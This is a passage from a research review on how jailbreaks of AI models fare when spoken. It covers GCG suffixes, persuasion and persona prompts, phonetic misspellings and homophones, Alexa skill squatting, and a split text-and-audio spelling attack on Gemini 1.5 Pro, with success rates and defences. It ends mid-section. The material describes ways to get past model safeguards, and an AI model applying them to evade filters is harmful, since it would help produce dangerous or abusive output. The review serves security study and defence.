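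Even without a transcript, an audio-native model receives only what the text-to-speech software pronounced, and the brackets and word boundaries may already be gone by then. When Ling and colleagues played prompts developed on Llama to two audio-native models, GCG's non-refusal scores were 0.320 on GLM-4-Voice and 0.060 on Qwen-Omni, compared with 0.740 and 0.520 for AutoDAN. These figures also reflect how well each kind of prompt transfers between models. Prompts that the team designed to be pronounceable generally survived speech, so prompts found by computer search can still be suitable for voice.

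### Long prompts also fail in speech

GCG's failure would not be good evidence about exact characters if speech weakened every text jailbreak, and early results made this seem possible. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone running ChatGPT's voice mode. When they asked 30 forbidden questions plainly, GPT-4o answered 7 (23%), by their own reading of the replies. They then put five ordinary-language jailbreak prompts in front of the questions. These prompts had worked well on earlier models in text, but GPT-4o answered in only 5 of 150 attempts (3%).

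Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to length and pauses. The prompts took an average of 171 seconds to say, and a pause between sentences could make GPT-4o reply before it had received the question. GPT-4o also gave a short refusal to most of the prompts, even when the question was "What is 1 + 1?", so the team suspected a safeguard that recognizes known jailbreaks. If they were right, those prompts failed because their wording was still recognizable to the safeguard when spoken.

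Shen and colleagues tried a shorter approach on the same app. They described a fictional setting and a character in a few sentences, waited for a reply, and then made the request as part of the story. This raised the success rate to 0.778.

Length also explains much of why jailbreaks worked less well as speech in Chen and colleagues' tests of audio-native models. Across five text jailbreaks, including GCG, the average success rate was 42.7% in text and 9.1% in speech. The four ordinary-language jailbreaks averaged between 41 and 136 seconds when spoken, while many audio-native models accept only about 30 seconds of sound. Speech also takes far more tokens than text. One kind of prompt took about 118 tokens as text and 1,175 as audio, while SpeechGPT accepts only 512. Given a long prompt with a worked example, Qwen2-Audio answered the question in the example instead of the real one. A cascaded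 system avoids the length problem because it turns the audio back into a short transcript.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of a jailbreak prompt that places sample questions and harmful answers before the request. It tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a success. In speech, the average success rate fell from 30.9% with one sample to 18.9% with two and 10.6% with three. The three-sample recordings averaged 330 seconds. Not every model followed this pattern. With one, two and three samples, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 1.2%, 65.9% and 0.4% of the requests.

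### Ordinary wording usually keeps its effect

Peng and colleagues also compared typed and spoken versions of each jailbreak, averaged over the 12 models.

| Form of the request | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| Persona without rules | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| Persuasion | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| Sample questions and answers | 15.6% | 42.3% |

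Plain requests and persuasion worked slightly better in speech than in text. The two jailbreaks based on fiction and personas lost much of their effect on average, but results varied widely between models. The persona prompt's success rate fell from 69.9% to 1.2% on SpeechGPT, which understands speech poorly, and rose from 12.2% to 72.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The persuasion figures are high partly because one success among 40 versions of a request was enough. The last row similarly counts a success with one, two or three samples. The same rules applied to text and speech, so they don't explain the differences between the columns.

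Newer models also respond to ordinary jailbreak wording when the recordings are short. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests in several ways and played recordings of them to ten open audio-native models. Recordings of conventional jailbreaks lasted 23 seconds on average, and those that gave the model a fictional role lasted 25. An automated judge counted an attack as successful if the model gave specific harmful help. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, conventional jailbreaks 17.6% and fictional roles 37.6%.

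Feng and colleagues gave the models only audio, so their figures don't show how much was lost between text and speech. They show that a jailbreak's wording can still affect a model after text-to-speech, though the effect varied widely. Jailbreaks that used fictional roles succeeded 86% of the time on Voxtral Small but only 5% on Audio Flamingo 3, which gave harmful answers to 22% of the plain requests.

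*Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares typed and spoken versions of the same narrative jailbreaks. When they were spoken in a neutral voice, the success rate rose from 44.4% to 48.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 86.1% to 88.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It fell from 98.8% to 80.3% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but that model refused only 13.1% of the spoken jailbreaks that failed. In the other failures, it stopped too early, repeated itself or did both. A low success rate in speech can therefore result from poor audio handling, and that protection would not last once developers fixed the fault.

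Fluent jailbreaks can also carry over between models. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested text jailbreaks that were prepared on one model, converted to speech and played to other models that accept both text and audio. The average success rate was 0.71 for persuasive prompts and 0.58 for prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, another automatic generator.

Speech therefore doesn't weaken text jailbreaks in general, though it can defeat long ones. Length is unlikely to explain GCG's failure, because its suffixes are short and Ling and colleagues held all their prompts to the same time limit. In that test, the recognizer transcribed nearly all the words in the fluent prompts correctly but often changed most of the words in the GCG prompts.

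## Sound-alike misspellings and homophones

A writer can also disguise a word by spelling it as it sounds, as in "pyneappul". Reading the word aloud to a speech recognizer should restore the ordinary spelling. But the recognizer may confuse homophones such as "flour" and "flower", and so hide a word that the writer spelled correctly.

### Misspelled Hinglish

People often type Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in Latin letters and spell the English words by ear, for example "dezain" for "design". Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested whether such spellings help harmful requests get past safety training. They rewrote 460 requests from three public test sets as English questions about hypothetical scenarios, turned the questions into Hinglish, and then misspelled the sensitive words by hand, changing four or five tokens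 per request.

They sent all three versions to four text models at six temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful. The success rates below are averages over all requests and settings. The last column shows how often answers to misspelled requests were relevant to the question, excluding refusals.

| Model | English | Hinglish | Misspelled Hinglish | Relevant answers, misspelled |
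|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 74.5% |

Misspelling roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which refused most of the English requests and could still read the altered ones. It did not help on Gemma or Mistral, whose answers also strayed from the question more often. All four are small, older models, but in a separate test with 110 image requests, Hinglish and misspelling also raised the success rate on Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator based on Gemini 3 Pro.

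OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of the English requests but only 7.39% of the misspelled Hinglish ones. Some of the drop may come from the Hindi rather than the misspellings, because the comparison leaves out correctly spelled Hinglish. A filter that blocks improbable text would not have helped either, because harmless requests in the same style looked just as improbable.

Aswal and Jaiswal attribute the success of misspellings to the way they split words into different tokens. They measured how much each token in a request contributed to a refusal by Llama. In English, "hate" contributed strongly. When they misspelled it as "haet", the tokenizer split it into "ha" and "et", and neither piece contributed much. They chose requests where misspelling had made a difference, so these cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

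Another of their experiments suggests that broken tokens are only part of the cause. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless English requests using Llama's internal states, then applied them to misspelled Hinglish. The classifiers were about 99% accurate in layers 7 to 17 but only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, in layers 24 to 32. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was therefore detectable in the middle layers despite the broken tokens, but was lost later. When the researchers trained only the layers after the 17th to treat misspelled Hinglish like English, the jailbreak success rate on 521 other requests fell from 46% to 22%.

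The study did not test speech. Reading the requests aloud should undo the misspellings but not the mixing of languages. The best available guess at what would remain is the Hinglish column, 24.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 34.3% for Llama. Some of the last step's effect might also survive, because not all of its changes were misspellings. In one published example, "specific" became the Hindi word "vishisht", which a recognizer would transcribe.

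### Which script the recognizer writes

"Ek poster design karo" means "design a poster". A recognizer could write it in Latin letters, in Devanagari (the usual script for Hindi), or in a mixture of the two. People typing informally mostly use Latin letters, according to annotators quoted in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026).

Recognizers may instead learn to write English words in the script of the surrounding language. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognizer for 65 Indian languages and dialects. Its training data excluded transcripts that mixed languages or scripts, so it is unlikely to switch scripts mid-sentence and would probably write "design" as "डिज़ाइन". *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR* (2026), which tests recognizers on Nepali-English podcasts, counts English words written in Devanagari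 as mistakes, using a measure called the script confusion rate.

Speech recognition can therefore remove the misspelling "dezain" and still produce a word that an English keyword list won't match, even if the speaker doesn't intend it. "डिज़ाइन" is standard Hindi spelling, though, so a filter that handles Hindi should recognize it more easily than an improvised misspelling, and a developer can add Hindi spellings to a keyword list.

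### Phonetic cloaking in Chinese

Writers have more options for this trick in Mandarin because many characters share a syllable. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) calls it phonetic cloaking and presents PCR-ToxiCN, a dataset of 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Half of the comments are offensive. In 352 comments, the writer replaced a word with other Chinese characters that sound the same or similar. Another 87 used Latin letters, 32 used digits and 29 combined methods.

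The team asked seven language models which comments were offensive. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are offensive with the share of offensive comments that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 0.672, but missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments. GPT-4o missed 141 but flagged only six harmless ones.

Replacement characters were the hardest to detect. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.528 on them and 0.832 on Latin letters. Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence and directly indicate a sound, whereas replacement characters can form an ordinary sentence. One insult written this way reads as a remark that a building is sheltered from the wind. When Guo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it concluded that the sentence contained no homophones and was harmless.

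Pronunciation information helped somewhat. When the researchers added a version of each comment in pinyin without tone marks (pinyin is the standard way of writing Mandarin sounds in Latin letters), GPT-4o's score rose from 0.597 to 0.651 and Qwen's from 0.627 to 0.668. GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments. Guo and colleagues report that an earlier project, *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), tried pinyin on machine-made replacements and found it ineffective. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) reports that models trained with information about how words sound were better at classifying text in Hinglish and in a mixture of Bengali and English.

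A recognizer goes further than pinyin prompting because it never receives the misleading characters. If the speaker says the intended word, the misspelling is gone, though the recognizer must still choose characters for the sound. If the speaker reads the replacement as written, the result depends on how close the two sounds are. Most real replacements are only near-homophones, often with a different tone, and a recognizer may transcribe that tone correctly and so keep the replacement. Digits can also remain in the transcript. Chinese speakers use "520" for "I love you" because the digits sound roughly like the phrase, but a recognizer will probably write "520" if someone reads them out as numbers.

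### How context chooses between homophones

For speakers who pronounce "flour" and "flower" alike, let *a* be the recording and *c* the surrounding words. The contribution of the sound cancels out, and only context is left:

P(flour | *a*, *c*) / P(flower | *a*, *c*) = P(flour | *c*) / P(flower | *c*).

A speech recognizer uses the surrounding words to choose between homophones, so it tends to choose the wrong one when the speaker means the less usual word. In "knead the flour into a dough", the other words make "flour" far more probable than "flower". In "she pressed the flour between the pages of a book", the recognizer will probably write "flower", even if the speaker meant "flour".

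Some sentences make sense with either homophone. Gao, Tian and Suo (2026), in *HearInContext*, give the example of adding flour, or a flower, to a shopping list. They built 3,764 such test cases in Mandarin and English, using synthetic speech, and played recognizers the same recording for each competing word. Each recording had about two competing words, so a recognizer that heard only the sentence could be right at most about half the time. On the English cases, Whisper-Large-v3 wrote the intended word 43.9% of the time.

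Four of the recognizers could also read earlier conversation. Without it, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was right in 44.0% of the English cases. Its accuracy rose to 73.7% when an assistant's earlier replies fitted the intended meaning without naming the word, and to 90.8% when a reply named it. An unrelated conversation lowered accuracy slightly, to 41.4%. Some errors remained even when a reply named the word, and recognizers that transcribe each sentence separately don't have this context.

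In *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the preference for common words on about 126 hours of Mandarin recordings. They counted character errors only in words that have homophones. Whisper-v3 had an error rate of 6.43% on common words and 24.74% on uncommon ones, while Qwen3-ASR had rates of 2.19% and 13.56%. Some errors don't change the meaning because they are alternative ways of writing the same word, such as "部份" and "部分" ("part").

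They also tested wordplay, using 80 short synthetic recordings of jokes in which a sound-alike replaces an expected word. Qwen3-ASR recovered only 31% of the unusual characters when the two sounded exactly the same, compared with 61% when the sounds differed slightly. Instructions describing typical patterns of wordplay raised recovery of the exact homophones to just 37%. This is the closest available measurement of what happens to phonetic cloaking in speech, although the sample is small and the jokes are harmless. Exact homophones mostly disappear when they replace a more familiar expression. The reverse can happen when the replacement is more familiar, so a recognizer might transcribe a spoken insult as a sentence about a building.

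Word error rate does not separate sound-alike errors from mishearings. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) uses a more informative measure for Mandarin and Japanese, the share of substituted characters that have the same reading as the correct ones. A high share means that the recognizer mostly identified the sounds correctly but produced the wrong written form.

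### Skill squatting on Alexa

Some speech recognition mistakes are predictable enough for an attacker to exploit. Amazon's Alexa runs third-party programs called skills, which users open by name. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) studied what happens if an attacker registers a skill under the name that Alexa tends to transcribe by mistake when a user asks for a different skill.

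Researchers sent Alexa recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers. They sent each recording 50 times because Alexa sometimes transcribed the same one differently. About 69% of the roughly 572,000 transcriptions were correct. For 24 words, Alexa was wrong more than half the time, and more than half of its errors were the same mistake. Eight of these common mistakes were homophones, such as "sale" for "sail". Another ten differed from the right word by a single speech sound, such as "what" for "wet".

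Speech recognizers do not always use dictionary spelling, so they can produce sound-alike misspellings from ordinary speech. For example, Alexa wrote "outshine" as "Outshyne", which the researchers class as a proper name, and "preferably" as "preferrably", a common misspelling.

To test the attack, Kumar and colleagues used half of the speakers to find 27 pairs of confusable skill names and the other half to request those skills. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 pairs, and more than half the time for 18. Requests for "Sell" always opened "Cell", and requests for "Sail" opened "Sale" 95% of the time. But requests for "Main" opened "Maine" only 3.1% of the time, and requests for "Boil" never opened "Boyle", even though Alexa had always transcribed "boil" incorrectly in plain transcription, nearly always as "Boyle". A homophone error in one setting may therefore not carry over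 to another.

An attacker can predict some mistakes without recordings of every word. The team worked out which speech sounds Alexa confused and used this to predict a mistake for 3,606 of 12,869 new words. Success also varied with accent, as the pair "Pal" and "Pow" worked 65.9% of the time on speakers from the Midland region of the United States and 37.7% of the time overall.

Kumar and colleagues kept their test skills private. Researchers in a parallel study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), submitted six skills to Amazon and Google to test this kind of attack, and all six passed the companies' checks. In both studies, the victim is a user who speaks normally and reaches the wrong program. Neither study tested whether a jailbreaker could get past a filter and still be understood. The error rates also come from a 2018 recognizer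 that transcribed isolated words with almost no context.

### Nonsense that becomes a command

Speech recognition systems also tend to transcribe nonsense syllables as familiar words. When Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith spoke the syllables "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, it transcribed them as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom" (*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, 2019).

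The researchers then looked for nonsense phrases that the system would recognise as commands. A program replaced the first consonants of words in five commands, such as "turn light blue", and discarded any result that was a real word. About 2,000 attempts produced three working versions of each command. One of them, "hurn glight squoo", was transcribed as "turn the lights blue". The researchers think the language model makes the attack easier, because once the system has recognised the first syllable as "turn", the model rates the rest of a familiar command as more likely.

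Three of 17 listeners recognized "turn on light" in one recording, and nobody recognized any other command. When a phone played the sounds to a microphone, the attack worked for only four of 225 combinations, and those did not always work when repeated.

This kind of attack hides a command from people nearby but not from a text filter, which would receive a transcript with the command in plain words, such as "turn the lights blue".

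Bispham and colleagues also built a mock banking skill for Alexa and tested it with sentences unrelated to banking. It answered "What is a currant" as if asked about the current balance. Loose matching, rather than the homophone, may explain this result, because the skill also responded with a balance to "How much ice-cream do I have". The researchers had given the skill only eight sample phrases for each action, and they expected commercial skills to be harder to fool.

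### Could a homophone hide a request?

For a homophone to work as a disguise, the recognizer has to write the harmless word, the filter has to accept it, and the chatbot has to interpret it as the other word. This is difficult because the recognizer and the chatbot both rely on context. If a sentence suggests baking strongly enough for the chatbot to recover "flour" from "flower", the recognizer will probably have written "flour" already. The recognizer might write "flower" if the sentence suggests a garden, but then the chatbot will probably interpret it that way too.

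A speech recognizer and a chatbot may still interpret a word differently if they have different context. Suppose a user talks about bread in one turn and says "flour" in an ambiguous sentence in the next. A recognizer that transcribes each turn separately may write "flower", while a chatbot that reads the whole conversation can work out that the user meant "flour". A filter that checks only the latest transcript would miss the intended meaning, but one that reads the whole conversation has the same context as the chatbot.

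The attacker also needs a harmless homophone for the word that the filter looks for. English has few of these, but Mandarin has many more. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that over 62% of Chinese characters have homophones. Even then, a filter that classifies whole requests can use the other words.

Chatbots may not reliably recover the intended word. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle Chinese sounds, found that people recovered words from their homophones almost perfectly and that models did much worse. In one task, every model spotted more than 90% of the punning words but found the word behind the pun far less often. The results suggest that models do at least as well when they first convert a word to its pronunciation and then look for other words that sound the same.

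An attacker can explicitly tell a model to interpret text by its pronunciation instead of its spelling. 0din's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Pronunciation Bypass" Tactic* (2025) describes a jailbreak that does this with stylized text. 0din is a program founded by Mozilla that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in AI models. On one test about an illegal drug, 0din lists scores between 41 and 77 for 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but does not explain how to read them. It rates the severity as low.

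Despite its name, Pronunciation Bypass is a text attack. If someone read the stylized words aloud as intended, a speech recognizer would probably spell them normally, and there would be nothing for the chatbot to decode. An attacker using spoken homophones would have to tell the chatbot that some words in the transcript are wrong, and a filter would also receive that instruction.

None of these studies demonstrated the complete attack, which would send a spoken homophone through a recognizer, a filter and a chatbot. The attack may be more likely to work on audio-native models. If a developer filters a separate transcript, the recognizer could write "flower" for the filter while the model receives only the sound. The model would then have to infer the right meaning from context, without also having to correct a wrong spelling.

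## Spelling a word aloud to Gemini 1.5 Pro

A word spelled letter by letter doesn't sound like the original, as a homophone does, so a recognizer may not restore it. The best-known test of spelling as a jailbreak is *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024. The team spelled words aloud to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's audio-native model, and reported a 70.67% success rate. But the attack worked almost as well when they said the words without spelling them.

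### One word in audio, the rest in text

Yang and colleagues split each request between text and audio. They typed a question with its most sensitive word missing and supplied a recording that spelled the word aloud. For a harmless question, the typed part might ask how to slice something, while the recording spelled "pineapple". They also typed instructions for Gemini to join the letters and answer the completed question. Those instructions controlled the form of the answer too, using techniques from an earlier text jailbreak.

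The team used 50 questions from AdvBench. GPT-4-turbo first simplified each question until it contained only one harmful word, and marked that word. Google's text-to-speech then read out that word's letters, with a new recording for every attempt. The team asked each question five times and ran the experiment three times, for 750 attempts per condition. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

The table gives the averages over the three runs. A question counts as answered if at least one of its five attempts produced a harmful answer.

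| What Gemini received | Questions answered | Attempts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain typed question | 0% | 0% |
| Letters typed, with the jailbreak instructions | 27.33% | 10.53% |
| Word spoken normally, with the instructions | 62.67% | 35.87% |
| Word spelled aloud, with the instructions | 70.67% | 43.20% |

Success depended heavily on the question. About 29% of the questions never received a harmful answer in a run. If each spelled attempt had an independent 43.20% chance of success, only about 6% of the questions would have gone without a harmful answer after five attempts.

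### How much the spelling added

Spelling the word aloud had a success rate 8 percentage points higher than saying it, a difference of four questions in 50. The standard error of such a difference would be about 9 points for two separate samples of 50 questions. Three runs with the same questions make the figures steadier than that, but they don't show how well the attack would work on other questions. Spelling may have helped a little or made no difference.

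The difference between text and audio is much larger. Spelling the word out succeeded on 27.33% of questions when typed and 70.67% when spoken, a rise of about 43 points. Saying the word normally, without spelling it, already gave 35 of those points, so the 70.67% mainly reflects the move from text to audio.

The rise from 0% to 27.33% could come from the separated letters, the jailbreak instructions or both. The plain typed question did not include those instructions, and no condition combined them with the whole word in text.

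The text conditions also had no audio attached, and attaching audio can itself change a model's behavior. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues typed complete harmful questions to four open models and attached recordings of silence or random noise. This changed the success rate on Alibaba's Qwen-Audio by up to 32.58 percentage points. They did not try this on Gemini. Testing it with typed letters and a silent recording would have shown whether Gemini responded to the spoken word or just to the presence of a sound file.

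### Why a split request may get through

Putting a harmful question into audio was rarely enough by itself to make Gemini answer it. When the team put 350 whole questions into audio, with a short typed request for detailed steps, Gemini answered only 1.81% of them, counting five attempts at each. The comparison with the spelling test is loose, because these questions came from a different test set and were asked without the jailbreak instructions.

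Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards detect explicit harmful content, and that spelling makes both inputs look harmless. This explanation only partly fits the spoken-word condition, where the recording contained the sensitive word in its ordinary form. A more likely reason is that neither input was a complete request. The typed question left out the sensitive word, and the recording contained only that word. A safeguard that checked the two inputs separately could miss the combined request whether the speaker spelled the word or said it normally.

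To look for a weakness inside the open models, the team also projected their internal states for 350 harmful questions and 350 harmless counterparts onto a two-dimensional map. In Qwen-Audio, the harmful and harmless questions formed fairly distinct groups when typed but mixed together when spoken. Its successor, Qwen2-Audio, still separated them in audio, but by a narrower margin than in text. This weaker separation in audio may explain why open models answered an average of 69.14% of spoken questions. It does not explain Gemini's results well, because Gemini refused nearly all the whole questions in audio, and the team could not examine its internal states.

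If splitting is the main problem, a filter should check the typed and spoken parts together. The survey by Feng and colleagues describes one such guard, SALMONN-Guard, and also tests VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper. VoiceShield cut the average success rate of conventional spoken jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 30.7%. Those jailbreaks were entirely in the audio. If a request were split, a guard that checked only the recording would receive the nine spelled letters without the question.

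### Typed instructions and an automatic judge

The attack needs an interface that accepts text and audio in the same message. In a voice-only assistant, the user would also have to speak the instructions and the incomplete question, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Typed text can matter a great deal. Qwen2-Audio answered 56.67% of questions spoken in full when a typed line asked for detailed steps, but 25.43% when it received the recording alone.

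Llama Guard 3 can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, so the true success rates may be somewhat lower. The team cites earlier work in which its verdicts on Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers agreed well with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.801). Llama Guard 3 scored all four conditions, so a small general bias would not remove the large gap between text and audio. Such a bias could matter for the 8-point gap between saying and spelling, particularly if the two conditions produced different kinds of answers.

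The judge's verdicts also don't show how often Gemini joined the letters correctly. Some attacks may have failed because Gemini got the word wrong, not because it refused. If so, a model that spells better could be easier to attack this way. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the team reported its results to the company, so the 2024 figures may not hold for current Gemini models.

### Later tests disagree

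Later papers call the attack SSJ ("speech-specific jailbreak") and use it as a baseline for new attacks. In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried it with 50 AdvBench questions on four open audio-native models. Their main success rate is the share of answers that a trained classifier judged to directly fulfill the harmful request. They also used a system based on Llama Guard to record whether each answer broke a safety policy and whether its risk score was above 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. Finally, they used a list of common refusal phrases to measure how often the model did not refuse.

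| Model | Whole question spoken: direct harmful answer | Spelling attack: direct harmful answer | Spelling attack: policy violation | Spelling attack: high risk score | Spelling attack: no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 8% | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0% | 2% | 2% | 18% | 62% |
| MERaLiON | 4% | 8% | 22% | 66% | 100% |
| Ultravox | 4% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 44% |
| Average | 4.5% | 4.5% | 11% | 28% | 57.5% |

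By the main measure, the spelling attack did no better on average than a plain spoken question. Li and colleagues explain that the models tended to repeat what the recording had spelled instead of answering. MERaLiON, a model from Singapore, never refused but gave a direct harmful answer only 8% of the time.

The success rate for the same MERaLiON answers could be 8%, 22% or 66%, depending on the measure. The average risk score rose from 8% for plain spoken questions to 28%, although the share of direct harmful answers did not change. Yang and colleagues also used Llama Guard, so the policy and risk columns are probably closer to their way of counting, but even the figures in those columns are far below 70.67%.

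Peng and colleagues obtained a success rate of about 72% for the spelling attack on Qwen2-Audio, compared with 8% in *StyleBreak*. They used GPT-4o as the judge, but a different judge can't explain the whole gap. Qwen2-Audio refused 76% of the time in *StyleBreak*, so the success rate there would have been only 24% even if the judge had counted every other answer as harmful.

The typed instructions may have caused the low figures. The general instruction in *StyleBreak* is to answer the question in the audio without repeating it. *StyleBreak* does not specify whether this replaced the original instructions in the spelling tests. If it did, the models may never have been clearly told to join the letters and complete a typed question, so the tests would have measured an incomplete version of the attack.

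Li and colleagues then combined the spelling attack with their own method, which rewrites requests in emotional language and varies the speaker's emotion, age and sex. With three tries per question, the average success rate was 25.5%, compared with 26.9% for the same method on ordinary spoken questions. Spelling again added nothing on average, but it raised the success rate on Qwen2-Audio (41.7% against 30.5%) and MERaLiON (47.9% against 37.8%) and lowered it substantially on the other two models.

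They also ran these attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with and without the style changes. On GPT-4o, the more resistant of the two, the changes raised success rates by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on the attack. This tested speaking style and doesn't isolate the effect of spelling.

Evidence on newer Gemini models mostly concerns complete requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) compares typed and spoken versions of explicitly harmful requests and finds that refusal rates stay high in audio and rise for the Gemini models. This is reassuring about speech in general, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused nearly all complete spoken requests and still failed when the team split them.

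Another part of the benchmark is more like a split request, because the safe response depends on something in the recording besides the words, such as who is speaking. When the researchers wrote this information into the transcript, the reference responses were almost always safe. Models did much worse when they had to get it from the sound. Models from 2026 can therefore still fail to combine what is in the audio with the rest of a request. This resembles the weakness in the spelling test, although none of these cues was a missing word.

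Researchers have also used spelling to make models that generate speech say banned words, which is the subject of the next section.

### The same attack through a speech recognizer

Yang and colleagues did not test a cascaded system, but their condition with typed letters gives a rough idea of how one would behave. They presented the letters as something a speaker in a recording was saying, so the model received nearly the same text as it would from a speech recognizer that wrote "P I N E A P P L E".

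A recognizer might instead write "pineapple", which removes the disguise. It might also confuse letters that sound alike, such as "P" and "B", so the text model would have to infer the word. A later section explains how recognizers format spelled letters.

Suppose a recognizer writes correct, separate letters in a share *p* of attempts and the whole word in the rest. If the text model behaves like Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate per attempt is

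*p* × 10.53% + (1 − *p*) × *r*,

where *r* is the success rate when the transcript contains the whole word. If *r* were zero, as it was for plain typed questions, the attack would succeed in at most 10.53% of attempts, about a quarter of the 43.20% for spoken letters. Over five attempts, the most favorable case for the attacker would be the 27.33% of questions that typed letters reached.

However, *r* may not be zero. It describes one of the missing conditions, in which the whole word appears in text with the jailbreak instructions. Those instructions might work better when the model doesn't have to assemble the word. Restoring the spelling would then help a keyword filter but make the text model behind it more likely to answer.

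*The Alignment Curse* offers a general argument about such cases. Let δ be an upper limit on how far a model's internal states for a spoken prompt differ from those for the same prompt in text, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The paper proves that the probabilities of an unsafe answer then satisfy

|P(unsafe | audio) − P(unsafe | text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

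With δ = 0.02, for example, the two success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. On Gemini, the success rates per attempt for typed and spoken letters differed by 32.67 points, which would require a δ of at least 0.21 if the internal states alone caused the gap. A separate safety filter that handled text better than audio could also have caused it.

The paper sets δ to zero for cascades because the model receives only text, and it concludes that a text jailbreak is guaranteed to carry over to speech. This holds only if the transcript matches the text that the attacker prepared, and recognizers garbled the machine-optimized suffixes. When a word is spelled aloud, the guarantee applies to whatever the recognizer writes. If it writes separate letters, the success rate would be the same as for typed letters, and if it joins them into a word, the rate would be *r*, which is unknown.

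A cascade would therefore probably have weakened this attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro, even if the transcript left the word as separate letters, because the missing word would have moved from audio into text, where the attack worked much less well. The developer could then join the typed and spoken parts before filtering them. Separate letters would still get past a simple keyword list, but a program can rejoin the letters, much as Bitton and colleagues' normalizer does with letters separated by punctuation.

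## Spelled letters and phonemes given to models that generate speech

Some audio-native models also reply in speech, so an attacker can try to make them say something abusive aloud. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on commercial speech models with a set of attacks they call HarmGen. They typed an abusive sentence without its offensive word and supplied the word as a recording, spoken normally, spelled letter by letter or sounded out phoneme by phoneme.

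The harm in these attacks is the recording itself. An attacker could record the sentence in their own voice, but the voice might identify them. A clip in a company's well-known synthetic voice hides the attacker and can embarrass the company. Conventional text-to-speech software does not refuse such sentences. Google's service and the open-source program IndexTTS read out every sentence that Chen and colleagues gave them. The attacks are needed only for the larger audio-native models, which developers have trained to refuse.

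### How phonemes differ from letters

A phoneme is a unit of sound that can distinguish one word from another, as the first sounds of "pin" and "bin" do. Linguists write phonemes in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which covers all languages. *Read to Hear* (2025), which describes a method for grading pronunciation, contrasts this alphabet with the simpler notation of the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. That dictionary was made for American English, uses 39 phonemes and lists over 134,000 words.

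"Pineapple" has nine letters but seven phonemes, which the dictionary writes as P AY N AE P AH L. The double "p" makes one sound, and neither "e" makes any. Spelling the word aloud produces 14 phonemes, many of which aren't in the word. Sounding it out gives something like "p, eye, n, a, p, uh, l", which approaches "pineapple" when said faster.

Letters also settle which word the speaker means, while homophones such as "flour" and "flower" have the same phonemes.

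### Sentences, trials and refusals

The request is like the one in the Gemini 1.5 Pro experiment, except that the model has to answer in speech. In a harmless version, the typed part would be "I like ___ on my pizza" and the recording would contain "pineapple". Typed instructions tell the model to identify the word, put it in the gap and read the whole sentence aloud without comment.

Chen and colleagues used three sets of abusive sentences:

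- Ethos, with 413 English sentences from YouTube and Reddit comments
- a set of 881 Chinese sentences from the social media platforms Zhihu and Tieba
- 62 sentences of their own, each with exactly one offensive word

They tried each sentence ten times and measured both the share of all trials that the model refused and the share of sentences that it refused in all ten trials. The second measure matters because an attacker needs only one usable recording. They identified refusals by their opening words, using a list they compiled from each model's answers. An answer that isn't a refusal may still contain the wrong word, so they also used automated classifiers to score how toxic the transcripts were.

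### Speaking the whole sentence

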